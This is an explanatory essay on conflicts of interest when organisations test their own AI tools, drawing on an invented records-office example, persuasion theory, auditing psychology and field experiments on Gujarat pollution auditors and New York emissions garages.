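# Conflicts of interest when organisations evaluate their own AI tools

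## Who tests an AI tool and who benefits when it passes

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model, or a product built on one, does well, how often it goes wrong and what harm it could do. Armed forces, hospitals, police forces, civil agencies and the companies that build AI models run evaluations, usually before a tool goes into service, and somebody in charge relies on the result when deciding whether to use it. The people who do the testing often want the tool. This is a conflict of interest because the evaluator, or the evaluator's boss, gains if the tool passes and loses if it fails.

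A conflict of interest can affect an evaluation even if nobody cheats. Testing an AI tool takes dozens of judgement calls, many of which could reasonably go either way, and a person who hopes the tool will pass will tend to find the reasons on that side more convincing. Using outside evaluators may not be the solution, because they may not understand the work and may wait months for access to the system. Organisations can separate a tool's owner from its evaluator in several ways, each with drawbacks, and the practical question is which of them change the evaluation's results.

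### Five roles, often fewer than five people

The developer builds the model or the tool. The mission owner is the unit that uses the tool or is responsible for fielding it, and it gains if the organisation adopts the tool. The evaluator is whoever designs, runs or interprets the test. The approving authority is the person or body that uses the evaluation to decide whether the tool may go into use. An outside overseer, such as a regulator or a legislature, can question the decision but often sees only what the others send it.

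An AI company fills the first four roles itself whenever it tests its own model and then releases it. It keeps much of its control even when it hires outside testers. The leading developers hold the data, the logs and the access to the model, so they largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A bank or hospital that buys such a model knows the setting in which the tool will work, but it rarely gets the information it needs from the developer to test the tool properly there.

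Government agencies combine the roles too. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the current US rules in an April 2025 memo. They cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. The agency tests its own tool, and then an internal reviewer who did not help develop it comments on the impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk must see these comments, but the memo gives the reviewer no veto. OMB also encourages agencies to leave risk acceptance to officials "accountable for the mission outcome", which comes close to having the same person run the mission and approve the tool. Chief AI Officers set up the independent reviews, but the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) also describes them as "change agents and AI advocates".

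A first-party evaluation is done by the organisation that builds or uses the tool, and a third-party evaluation by a body outside that organisation, whoever pays for it. Some papers use "third-party" differently. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls contracted testers "second-party" and keeps "third-party" for independent ones. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, apply "third-party" to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes people who work elsewhere in the same organisation.

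Outsiders do a great deal of testing, as measured by the number of publications. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covered 248 sources that reported evaluations after a model's release. Of these, 211 were fully third-party, 17 were fully first-party, and 20 came from model providers that reported on rivals' models alongside their own. But these evaluations appear after the model is released and the approving authority has made its decision.

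### How a test can lean without a lie

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues divide an evaluation into developing it, conducting it and interpreting it, and see a conflict of interest for AI companies in all three. A finer division and an example show more clearly where the conflict affects an evaluation. The example that follows is invented.

A government records office releases documents to members of the public who ask for them. It must hold back any document that contains private information about an individual. The office has a large backlog, and it buys a tool that reads each document and marks it "release" or "withhold". The head of the office, who is the mission owner, asks two of her own analysts to evaluate the tool, and will take the result to the ministry's technology board, the approving authority. Suppose that on 1,000 documents drawn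 at random from the backlog the tool would perform like this:

| | Documents | Marked correctly | Accuracy | Private documents | Private documents caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean typed pages | 800 | 776 | 97% | 60 | 50 |
| Scans, faxes, handwriting | 200 | 124 | 62% | 40 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 100 | 60 |

The analysts first decide what to ask. They could fairly ask whether the tool gets through the backlog faster than the clerks do, which it is bound to, or whether the office will release more private documents by mistake than it does now, which it might. A 2024 report on AI accountability from the US telecommunications agency NTIA separated evaluations that check a maker's own claims from those that apply criteria independent of the claims. If the vendor claims only high accuracy on typed text, the tool easily passes the first kind of evaluation.

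An organisation can also decide that its own AI tool raises no hard questions. In the 2025 US federal inventory, agencies listed 110 AI uses that they had judged not to be high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. The agencies may well be right in most of the 110 cases, but they are judging tools that they want to use.

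The choice of metric also matters. Accuracy, the share of documents that the tool marks correctly, is nearly worthless for this job. The tool scores 90%, but so would a program that marked every document "release", because 900 of the 1,000 documents contain nothing private. The tool catches 60% of the private documents, so 40 of them go out to the public for every 1,000 documents processed. Both figures are true, and an analyst who reports accuracy has given the number most people ask for.

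The analysts could raise the score even more through their choice of test documents. Someone has to label each document by hand, typed pages are quicker to label, and the office plans to phase out faxes, so the analysts could drop the 200 hard documents for reasons that would satisfy most readers. Accuracy would then rise from 90% to 97%. If they dropped only half of the hard documents, with an average share of errors, the tool would get 838 out of 900 right, or 93%. A stricter metric would not prevent this, since dropping all the hard documents would also raise the share of private documents caught, from 60% to 83%.

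Suppose the office sets a pass mark of 95% before the test. The tool then passes only if the office leaves out the hard documents. If the office instead chooses the mark after a first look at the results, it could pick 90% so that the tool passes.

British police faced a similar choice over the score above which a face-recognition system reports a possible match. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes what happened, based on police documents. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory, reviewing the system for the Home Office, had found it more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which reduced the bias considerably, but reversed the order the following month after forces complained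 of fewer "investigative leads". Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access To Deeply Flawed Facial Recognition Tech* reported that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%. The forces' concern about usefulness was reasonable, and the lost matches presumably included some correct ones, but the people who wanted the leads had a large say in how much risk of a false match other people should bear.

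The way a test is run can also inflate the score. Suppose the records office tests in batches of 200 documents because labelling is slow. Chance alone typically moves a batch's score by about two percentage points. If the tool's true accuracy is 90%, an office that runs five batches, attributes the weak results to early technical problems and reports only the best can expect a score of about 92.5%. The vendor might also adjust the tool between runs on the same documents until its settings suit those documents better than any others. OMB encourages agencies to check for this kind of overfitting.

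The analysts then recheck the documents the tool got wrong. Some of these errors are arguable, since reasonable people differ on whether, for example, a work telephone number is private information. The analysts don't recheck the documents the tool got right, where they might also find doubtful calls. If they had earlier dropped half of the hard documents, they would have 62 errors among 900 documents. Setting aside 20 of those errors as arguable raises the score to 838 out of 880, or 95.2%, and the tool passes.

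An organisation can report the 95.2% to its board and put the exclusions in an annex or omit them, and it can keep a failed test to itself. Overseers depend on reporting more than on any other step. In the face-recognition case, the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, called this "disappointing" given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

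Finally, the technology board decides whether to approve the tool, based on one page and one number. Even if the number is bad, the tool can go ahead, because the head of the office can call the first six months a pilot. Under OMB's rules, pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum safeguards if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, although agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. Agencies can also avoid the safeguards in other ways. When the deadline for the safeguards passed in April 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had relabelled some of their AI uses as not high-impact, and NASA had not completed the independent review of its one high-impact use, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

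An evaluator with no stake would face every one of these choices and would get some of them wrong, but the mistakes would have no reason to line up. (Formal models of honest but interested evaluators make this idea exact.)

### Eight ways to separate the owner from the evaluator

A structural separation is a rule that removes one part of an evaluation from the mission owner's control. Eight such rules cover most of what governments and companies have tried or proposed.

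| Separation | The rule | What changes at the records office |
|---|---|---|
| Different staff | People who neither built the tool nor will use it do the testing | Analysts from another department judge the arguable errors |
| Separate reporting line | The evaluator answers to someone other than the mission owner | The analysts' promotion no longer depends on the head of the office |
| Separate budget | The mission owner cannot cut the money for the test | The test stays at 1,000 documents when funds run short |
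| Outside choice of evaluator | Someone else picks who tests | The office cannot shop around for a lenient tester |
| Outside standard-setting | Someone else fixes the question, the metric and the pass mark, and does so in advance | The tool has to catch a set share of private documents |
| Guaranteed access to evidence | The evaluator can see data, logs, the system and earlier results as of right | The analysts draw their own sample, faxes included |
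| Right to publish | The evaluator can release findings without the owner's consent | A failed test reaches the board and the public |
| Power to stop deployment | The tool cannot go into service over the evaluator's objection | Calling it a pilot no longer helps |

Software engineers practised independent verification and validation, in which people outside a project check its critical software, long before the present wave of AI. NASA names technical, managerial and financial independence as its key parameters, which roughly mean different staff, a separate reporting line and a separate budget. The National Academies describe independence as the team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint". They also observe that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut this checking when they ought to expand it, which is the best argument for giving it a separate budget.

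An evaluator can be independent of a tool's developer in some ways but not others. OMB's memo guarantees that the internal reviewer is a different person from the developer, but little more. The Pentagon's test office, which oversees the operational testing of US weapons, reports to the Secretary and to Congress. Embedded evaluators, outsiders to whom an AI company gives access much like an employee's, may see a great deal and still have to negotiate what they can publish. A contractor has its own staff and managers but still works for a customer, and Thurnherr and colleagues point out that third-party evaluators who need repeat business from AI companies have a reason to keep their assessments favourable.

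Evaluators with the authority to design a test may still depend on others for the means to run it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier, and can also run, repeat and sustain the tests. They distinguish authority over a test's design from control of the infrastructure it needs, which includes computing power, data, funding and access to the model. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that had design authority without control of the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence.

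A standard set by an outside body may not bind anyone. The National Physical Laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64 for police face recognition and the Home Office has adopted it, yet some live systems run at 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* attributes the variation to the lack of a legal standard. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought independence was especially important in setting thresholds, because people have to accept the process as well as the number. Some wanted developers to supply the basic model of the risks and outsiders to challenge it. Participants also said that the same organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it.

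### Should the owner run the test at all?

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the accountability report, draws on public comments from companies, trade groups and researchers to present the arguments for and against first-party evaluation. The arguments in favour are that the people who build or use a system have access to the relevant material, and that measuring their own practice tends to improve how they manage risk. In March 2024, NTIA also considered internal evaluations more mature and robust than independent ones. BSA, a software trade group, warned that if firms had to publish their internal assessments, they would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems. If BSA is right, counting published reports would not show how much thoroughness was lost by requiring publication.

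Speed and secrecy can both be reasons against relying on outside testers. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that when harm may be near and no good test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so. They also argue that some tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, may need classified data that few outsiders can see. NTIA acknowledged that giving outsiders access to a system can also expose trade secrets, controls against misuse and personal data.

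NTIA still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and they often keep the results private. The engineers' association IEEE called it "a clear conflict of interest" to let developers certify their own software. NTIA added that other industries had found independent evaluation necessary, and that the public would not keep trusting results without it. It wanted both self-assessment and independent evaluation, and recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems where regulators have the authority.

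Several critics of compulsory audits told NTIA that it was too early for them, because there were no mature, accepted standards to audit against. Some commenters also objected to the price, especially for smaller businesses. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit, while the Certification Working Group, another commenter, thought an audit cost little compared with developing the system. In a response included in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation wanted American businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers rather than "more auditors and lawyers". Other commenters feared that audits would become box-ticking or give weak systems undeserved credibility.

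The argument that insiders should test a tool because they know more about it is partly circular. They know more in part because they decide what outsiders may see. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers who restricted evaluators' access to model details and demanded very fast results. Outsiders can still find some problems when an organisation cooperates. Kim and colleagues tried their method, which uses interviews, data and test results, on a document-tagging tool at a large private firm, a case similar to the invented records office, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They found problems specific to each system. But they were trying out a method and did not compare their findings with those of the organisations' own testers. How much more favourable owners' results are, and how much outsiders miss, are empirical questions.

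## How a stake in the result can bias an honest evaluation

A mission owner can get a weak tool approved while reporting only true results, so rules against lying are not enough to prevent bias. The owner can choose a test that weak tools pass, or run several fair tests and report only the best result. Even an evaluator who does neither may sincerely interpret ambiguous evidence in the owner's favour.

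### Choosing the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether someone who cannot lie can sway a rational decision-maker who knows what they are trying to do. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth is. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the full outcome to the judge. The numbers in the example apply equally well to AI tools.

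Suppose 30% of the tools submitted to an approving authority are fit for use, and nobody knows in advance which ones. The authority approves a tool if the evidence makes it at least 50% likely to be fit. It would reject every tool if it had no test, since each would be only 30% likely to be fit, while a perfect test would let it approve the 30% that are.

The mission owner wants approval either way, and does better with a worse test. The owner's ideal test passes every fit tool and 3/7 of the unfit ones. For every 100 tools, it gives these results:

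| | Fit | Unfit | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A tool that passes is exactly 50% likely to be fit, which is just enough for approval. The authority therefore approves 60% of tools, twice as many as with a perfect test, and half of those are unfit. The authority reasons correctly and knows how the owner designed the test, but the test doesn't make its decisions any more accurate. Out of 100 tools, it correctly approves 30 fit ones and correctly rejects 40 unfit ones, so it is right about 70. It would also have been right about 70 if it had rejected every tool, because 70 are unfit.

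The owner can let through at most 3/7 of the unfit tools before a pass stops being convincing. If 50 unfit tools passed along with the 30 fit ones, a tool that passed would have only a 37.5% chance of being fit, and the authority would approve nothing. In general, if a share *p* of tools is fit and the authority requires a probability of at least *t* that a tool is fit, the owner can win approval for a share *p*/*t* of all tools. Raising *t* from 50% to 75% cuts approvals from 60% to 40%, and raising it to 90% cuts them to 33%. A stricter authority approves fewer bad tools, but the owner still gains from choosing the test. Robertson, who studied the same courtroom example, found that the prosecutor gains even if the judge is extremely averse to convicting the innocent, provided the prosecutor does not underestimate that aversion.

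Nobody designs a test to pass exactly 3/7 of bad tools, but an owner can get close to that share with a test that avoids the tasks some bad tools fail at. At the records office, a test using only clean typed pages passes the good tools, which can read everything, and also the bad tools that fail only on faxes.

Registering the test in advance does not solve this problem, because the owner still picks the design. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered drug trials as an especially clear case of their model, because the company must file the design before it gathers any data and cannot depart from it later. They also show that letting the owner withhold results does not change the outcome, as long as the authority knows which test the owner ran and can verify any results it shows, because the authority can treat missing results as a bad sign.

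Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that 60% is the most an owner with the same aims could achieve under any arrangement for communicating with the authority. Real owners will usually achieve less, partly because they do not know what share of tools is fit. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If that court convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the true share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

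The owner's ideal test is also fragile, because a tool that passes it only just meets the authority's threshold. A little unfavourable evidence from another source is enough to get the tool rejected, which is a good argument for letting the authority run even a small test of its own. In theory, the authority could also force the owner to run a fully informative test by announcing that it will reject any tool that isn't certain to be fit. But AI tests don't deliver certainty, and the authority would be tempted to break its own rule for a tool that is 90% likely to be fit.

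The owner's gain also depends on the kind of decision. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist pays for a study to influence a politician, who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or none at all, depending on how much the lobbyist's preferred policy varies with the facts. Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that this fits badly with the observation that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that politicians may not be fully rational or that lobbyists may distort results afterwards. For AI tools, the example suggests that owners have more reason to choose a slanted test when approval is all-or-nothing than when a tool can be partly approved, such as for typed pages only.

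### Reporting the best of several tests

The records office could also raise its tool's score by reporting only the best of several fair tests. The gain depends on the number of tests and the size of the chance errors. If a tool is right 90% of the time, its scores on different sets of 100 documents have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

If the owner draws five separate sets, the best score is at or below the true accuracy only if all five are. For errors that fall evenly on both sides, this happens one time in 32. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces figures by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler for how far the best of several scores lies above the truth on average, assuming independent errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution:

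| Number of tests | Average inflation, in standard deviations | With errors of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |

Reporting the best of five tests therefore raises a true score of 90% to 93.5% on average. The effect is larger when the tool has to reach a pass mark. If the pass mark is 95%, the tool has about a 6% chance of passing on one set of 100 documents, and about a 26% chance of passing at least once in five sets.

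The inflation is smaller if the tests share documents, because much of their random error is then the same. If the errors of any two tests have a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table halve. On the other hand, 3 points is a modest error for an AI test. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites work in which changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, moved scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 15 points.

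Fair tests can also give different results for reasons other than luck. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, all of which appear in published evaluations. The set-ups differed in the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the method of extracting the model's answer. One model's score ranged from 31% to 89%, but it was 88% under the ordinary set-up, and ten of the 12 models could gain no more than 1.5 points over their ordinary scores. An owner who chooses among such set-ups could therefore lower a rival tool's score much more than they could raise a favourite's.

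Many evaluators now use an AI model to mark another model's answers, which gives them another choice to make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that such judges correctly classified answers as accurate or inaccurate 96.5% of the time on average. Yet more detailed instructions made the judges less lenient by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to a different judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. A tool's owner could defend almost any of these judges by pointing to its accuracy.

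Even a neutral buyer who tests ten vendors' tools and picks the one with the highest score will usually overestimate it, because selecting the best score inflates it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on public rankings of AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, which sets 500 software tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

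A stake gives the owner a reason to run more tests and report only the best result. Companies can do the same by privately testing several variants of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) works out the statistics of this practice. The remedy is to retest the winner on new tasks or to correct its score statistically. When Xu and colleagues chose the top model on half of the tasks and rescored it on the other half, the original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced this to 0.73. But the correction needs every candidate's results, so readers cannot apply it when the owner reports only the best run. Larger tests also help, since using four times as many tasks halves the inflation in the winner's score.

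### Believing the convenient answer

A rational owner could use either of these methods on purpose, but psychologists also describe a bias that nobody has to intend. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) developed their theory in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to explain how accounting firms came to approve the misleading accounts of companies such as Enron. US law requires listed companies to have outside auditors, but the companies hire, pay and fire them, a problem that MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* had also pointed out. Moore and colleagues argue that most auditors slant their conclusions without noticing, a process they call "moral seduction", and that deliberate corruption is the exception. Economists had usually assumed that an auditor chooses between an honest audit and collusion.

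The bias starts when people with a stake in the result look for evidence that supports the answer they want, and examine opposing evidence more critically if they can't ignore it. The analysts at the records office did this when they rechecked only the documents that the tool had got wrong. Moore and colleagues cite research in which professionals were as open to this bias as anyone else. Later experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, suggest that people believe their own slanted assessments.

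Small concessions then grow. An auditor allows a borderline accounting practice one year. The next year the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor can't object without admitting that the first decision was wrong. After a few more years, the two are hiding the problem together. An evaluator who approved a tool's pilot is in much the same position when asked to approve the full system.

Review by a second person is weaker protection than it seems. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This is a problem for arrangements in which the owner evaluates the tool and the authority only checks the report.

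Making evaluators answer for their work can help or hurt, depending on whom they answer to. People who must justify themselves to a boss whose wishes they know tend to come up with reasons for what the boss wants. Moore and colleagues expect more self-critical thinking from people who answer to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had an internal group that was supposed to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

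The evidence from actual audits is weaker than the theory. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagreed about whether consulting fees had biased auditors, and that they had only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors harmed audits. Nelson, a critic, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Because unconscious bias leaves no incriminating memo, the lack of one is little evidence that an auditor was unbiased, but the theory is also hard to refute in any single case. Experiments that randomly assign people a stake test the theory better.

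### What independence can cost

Separating the owner from the evaluation can also lose information. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about the options does best to approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, as long as their aims are not too far apart. The subordinate then has the real authority. Overwork and urgency also shift real authority to the subordinate, because they leave the superior no time to learn about the options.

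A better-informed superior can correct for a subordinate's bias, but subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of the records office looks for a tool to propose to the ministry's board. Her favourite tool is worth 80 to the board, and the board's own favourite would be worth 100. If the board does not investigate, she always learns enough to make a proposal, and the board gets 80. Now suppose the board has a 50% chance of learning enough to choose for itself, and she responds by working less, so her own chance also falls to 50%. The board gets 100 half of the time. In the other half it depends on her, and half of those times she has nothing to propose and the board gets nothing. The average is 70, which is worse than if the board had not investigated. If the board's chance rises to 90% and hers falls to 10%, the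 average is about 91, before subtracting anything for the board's own effort.

Subordinates may also withhold what they already know. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from the superior's benefits from keeping the superior poorly informed. A subordinate who has the final say does not have this reason to withhold information.

This argument applies to some AI evaluations much more than to others. Aghion and Tirole point out that closer checking improves behaviour if both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Both sides also know in advance that a tool shouldn't release private documents, so an outsider should be able to check for this with little damage to the office's initiative. Outside checking could do more damage when the office is finding out which of its jobs a tool could usefully do, because that depends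 on the curiosity of people who know the work.

Outside evaluators also have stakes, such as the hope of repeat business. According to Moore and colleagues, companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and some audit firms may offer a low first price to win profitable business later.

A tester who wants a reputation for finding faults has the opposite bias, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's arithmetic applies in reverse. Suppose 70% of tools are fit, so the authority would approve them all without a test. The fault-finder's best honest test fails every unfit tool and just under 3/7 of the fit ones. Almost 60% of tools fail, and nearly half of those are fit. Having someone other than the owner choose the test only helps if that person wants to avoid both passing unfit tools and failing fit ones.

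### What each separation should change

These theories predict different effects for the eight separations. The table shows each separation on its own, on the assumption that the mission owner keeps control of everything else.

| Separation | Against an easy test | Against reporting the best run | Against motivated judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different staff | None | None | Some |
| Separate reporting line | None | None | Strong |
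| Separate budget | None | Some, if it pays for larger tests | None |
| Outside choice of evaluator | None, unless the evaluator designs the test | None | Strong |
| Outside standard-setting | Strong | Strong, if the standard fixes which run counts | Some |
| Guaranteed access to evidence | Some, if it allows a second test | Strong | None |
| Right to publish | None | Strong, if it covers every run | None |
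| Power to stop deployment | None | None | None |

Having outsiders set the standard should reduce bias the most, because it is the only separation that directly takes away the owner's choice of test. It also leaves fewer judgement calls that an evaluator hoping for a good result could get wrong. Having different staff run the evaluation should help much less, since they use the owner's test, give the results to the owner and may still work for the same boss.

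The veto in the bottom row should matter only in combination with access or control of the test. An evaluator who has a veto but sees only the owner's evidence is in the same position as the authority in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, which could reject any tool and still approved 30 unfit ones. With access or control of the test, the veto might have a large effect, because the owner can no longer ignore a bad result.

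Some popular reforms should have no effect. A rational authority has already allowed for the owner choosing the test, so disclosing it doesn't help. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore went further in a 2002 article on auditing (summarised by Management And Accounting Web), arguing that disclosure could make auditors more biased. They also argued that stricter accounting standards were unlikely to help, because even slight ambiguity is enough to produce bias. Heavier penalties for fraud should not affect people who believe what they report.

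Each mechanism also responds to a different check, so an authority that suspects bias could find out which one is at work. If a score is too high because the owner reported the best run, it should fall when someone repeats the same test on new documents. If motivated marking raised the score, it should fall when disinterested people re-mark the same answers without knowing the first marks. If the owner chose an easy test, the score should stay high under both checks and fall only when someone else designs the test.

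## Experiments on who chooses, pays and briefs the evaluator

Repeating a measurement is a simple way to check whether an evaluator reported it truthfully. Economists did this on a large scale in the Indian state of Gujarat, after taking away polluting factories' power to choose and pay their own auditors. Researchers have also studied the same question among garages, rating agencies, forensic psychologists and doctors. None of this work involved AI, but it is useful because it let researchers compare evaluators who had a stake with others who did the same job with a smaller stake, a different one or none.

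### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the High Court of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory in the category studied hires and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the factory's air and water pollution, and report the readings in a standard format. As safeguards, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, a firm may not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their licence.

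Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audit reports unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably reporting figures without taking measurements.

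The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Working with the regulator, the researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
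- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. Auditors in the more accurate half, judged against the repeat readings, got 52,500 rupees, and the rest got 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise repeat readings at factories under the old system. The legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported 7% of factories over this limit, compared with 59% in the repeat readings. They reported 73% of factories just under it, at 75% to 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% in the repeat readings. They even missed some very clean factories, probably because making up a narrow pass cost less than documenting a very low reading.

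The picture was similar for the other pollutants. These are the approximate shares of all readings that fell within the legal limits:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore eliminated about 80% of the false reports. But auditors working under it still reported 39% of factories as just under the particulate limit, when only 14% were.

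The improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system. Comparing these firms' readings directly with the repeat readings gave a result in the same direction, although it could more easily have been due to chance.

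Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits barely changed, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to the regulator's focus on the worst violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty factories, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

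The experiment cannot show which change caused the effect, because the researchers introduced random assignment, the central fund and the repeat readings together. The flat fee was also nearly twice what auditors usually earned. There were too few factories to test each part separately.

Pollution reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, although it compares two periods and the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at an old-system factory also became more accurate at such factories, so the fear of being caught probably mattered. Higher pay alone probably did not, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still report inaccurately.

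Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some checking. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could bribe an auditor it had not chosen. And an auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory work would have to skip some of it. This reasoning about incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

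Even before the Gujarat experiment started, the factories did not set the pollution limits, and the auditors had to use a fixed format. In theory, outside standard-setting should protect an evaluation better than any other single separation of roles, but this assumes that the evaluator reports true results. The Gujarat auditors' paperwork looked honest, but they falsely passed 29% of readings.

The new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution control, and the researchers put the benefits at about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

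### Drivers who choose their garage

New York's car emissions tests offer a rough way to separate the effects of some of the Gujarat changes. The state licenses private garages to test cars, fixes the price and sends inspectors, some of them undercover, to check on the garages. But drivers choose which garage to use, and since garages can't compete on price, they have a reason to compete on leniency.

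*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Cars passed 93% of the time. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, so the garage passed roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times this effect. The result remained after adjusting for the area and for each car's mileage, age and model.

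A garage has far more at stake than the test fee, which was about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year.

Garages in busy areas might differ from other garages for reasons unrelated to competition, so the researchers looked at cases where competition shouldn't matter. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also did not affect the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

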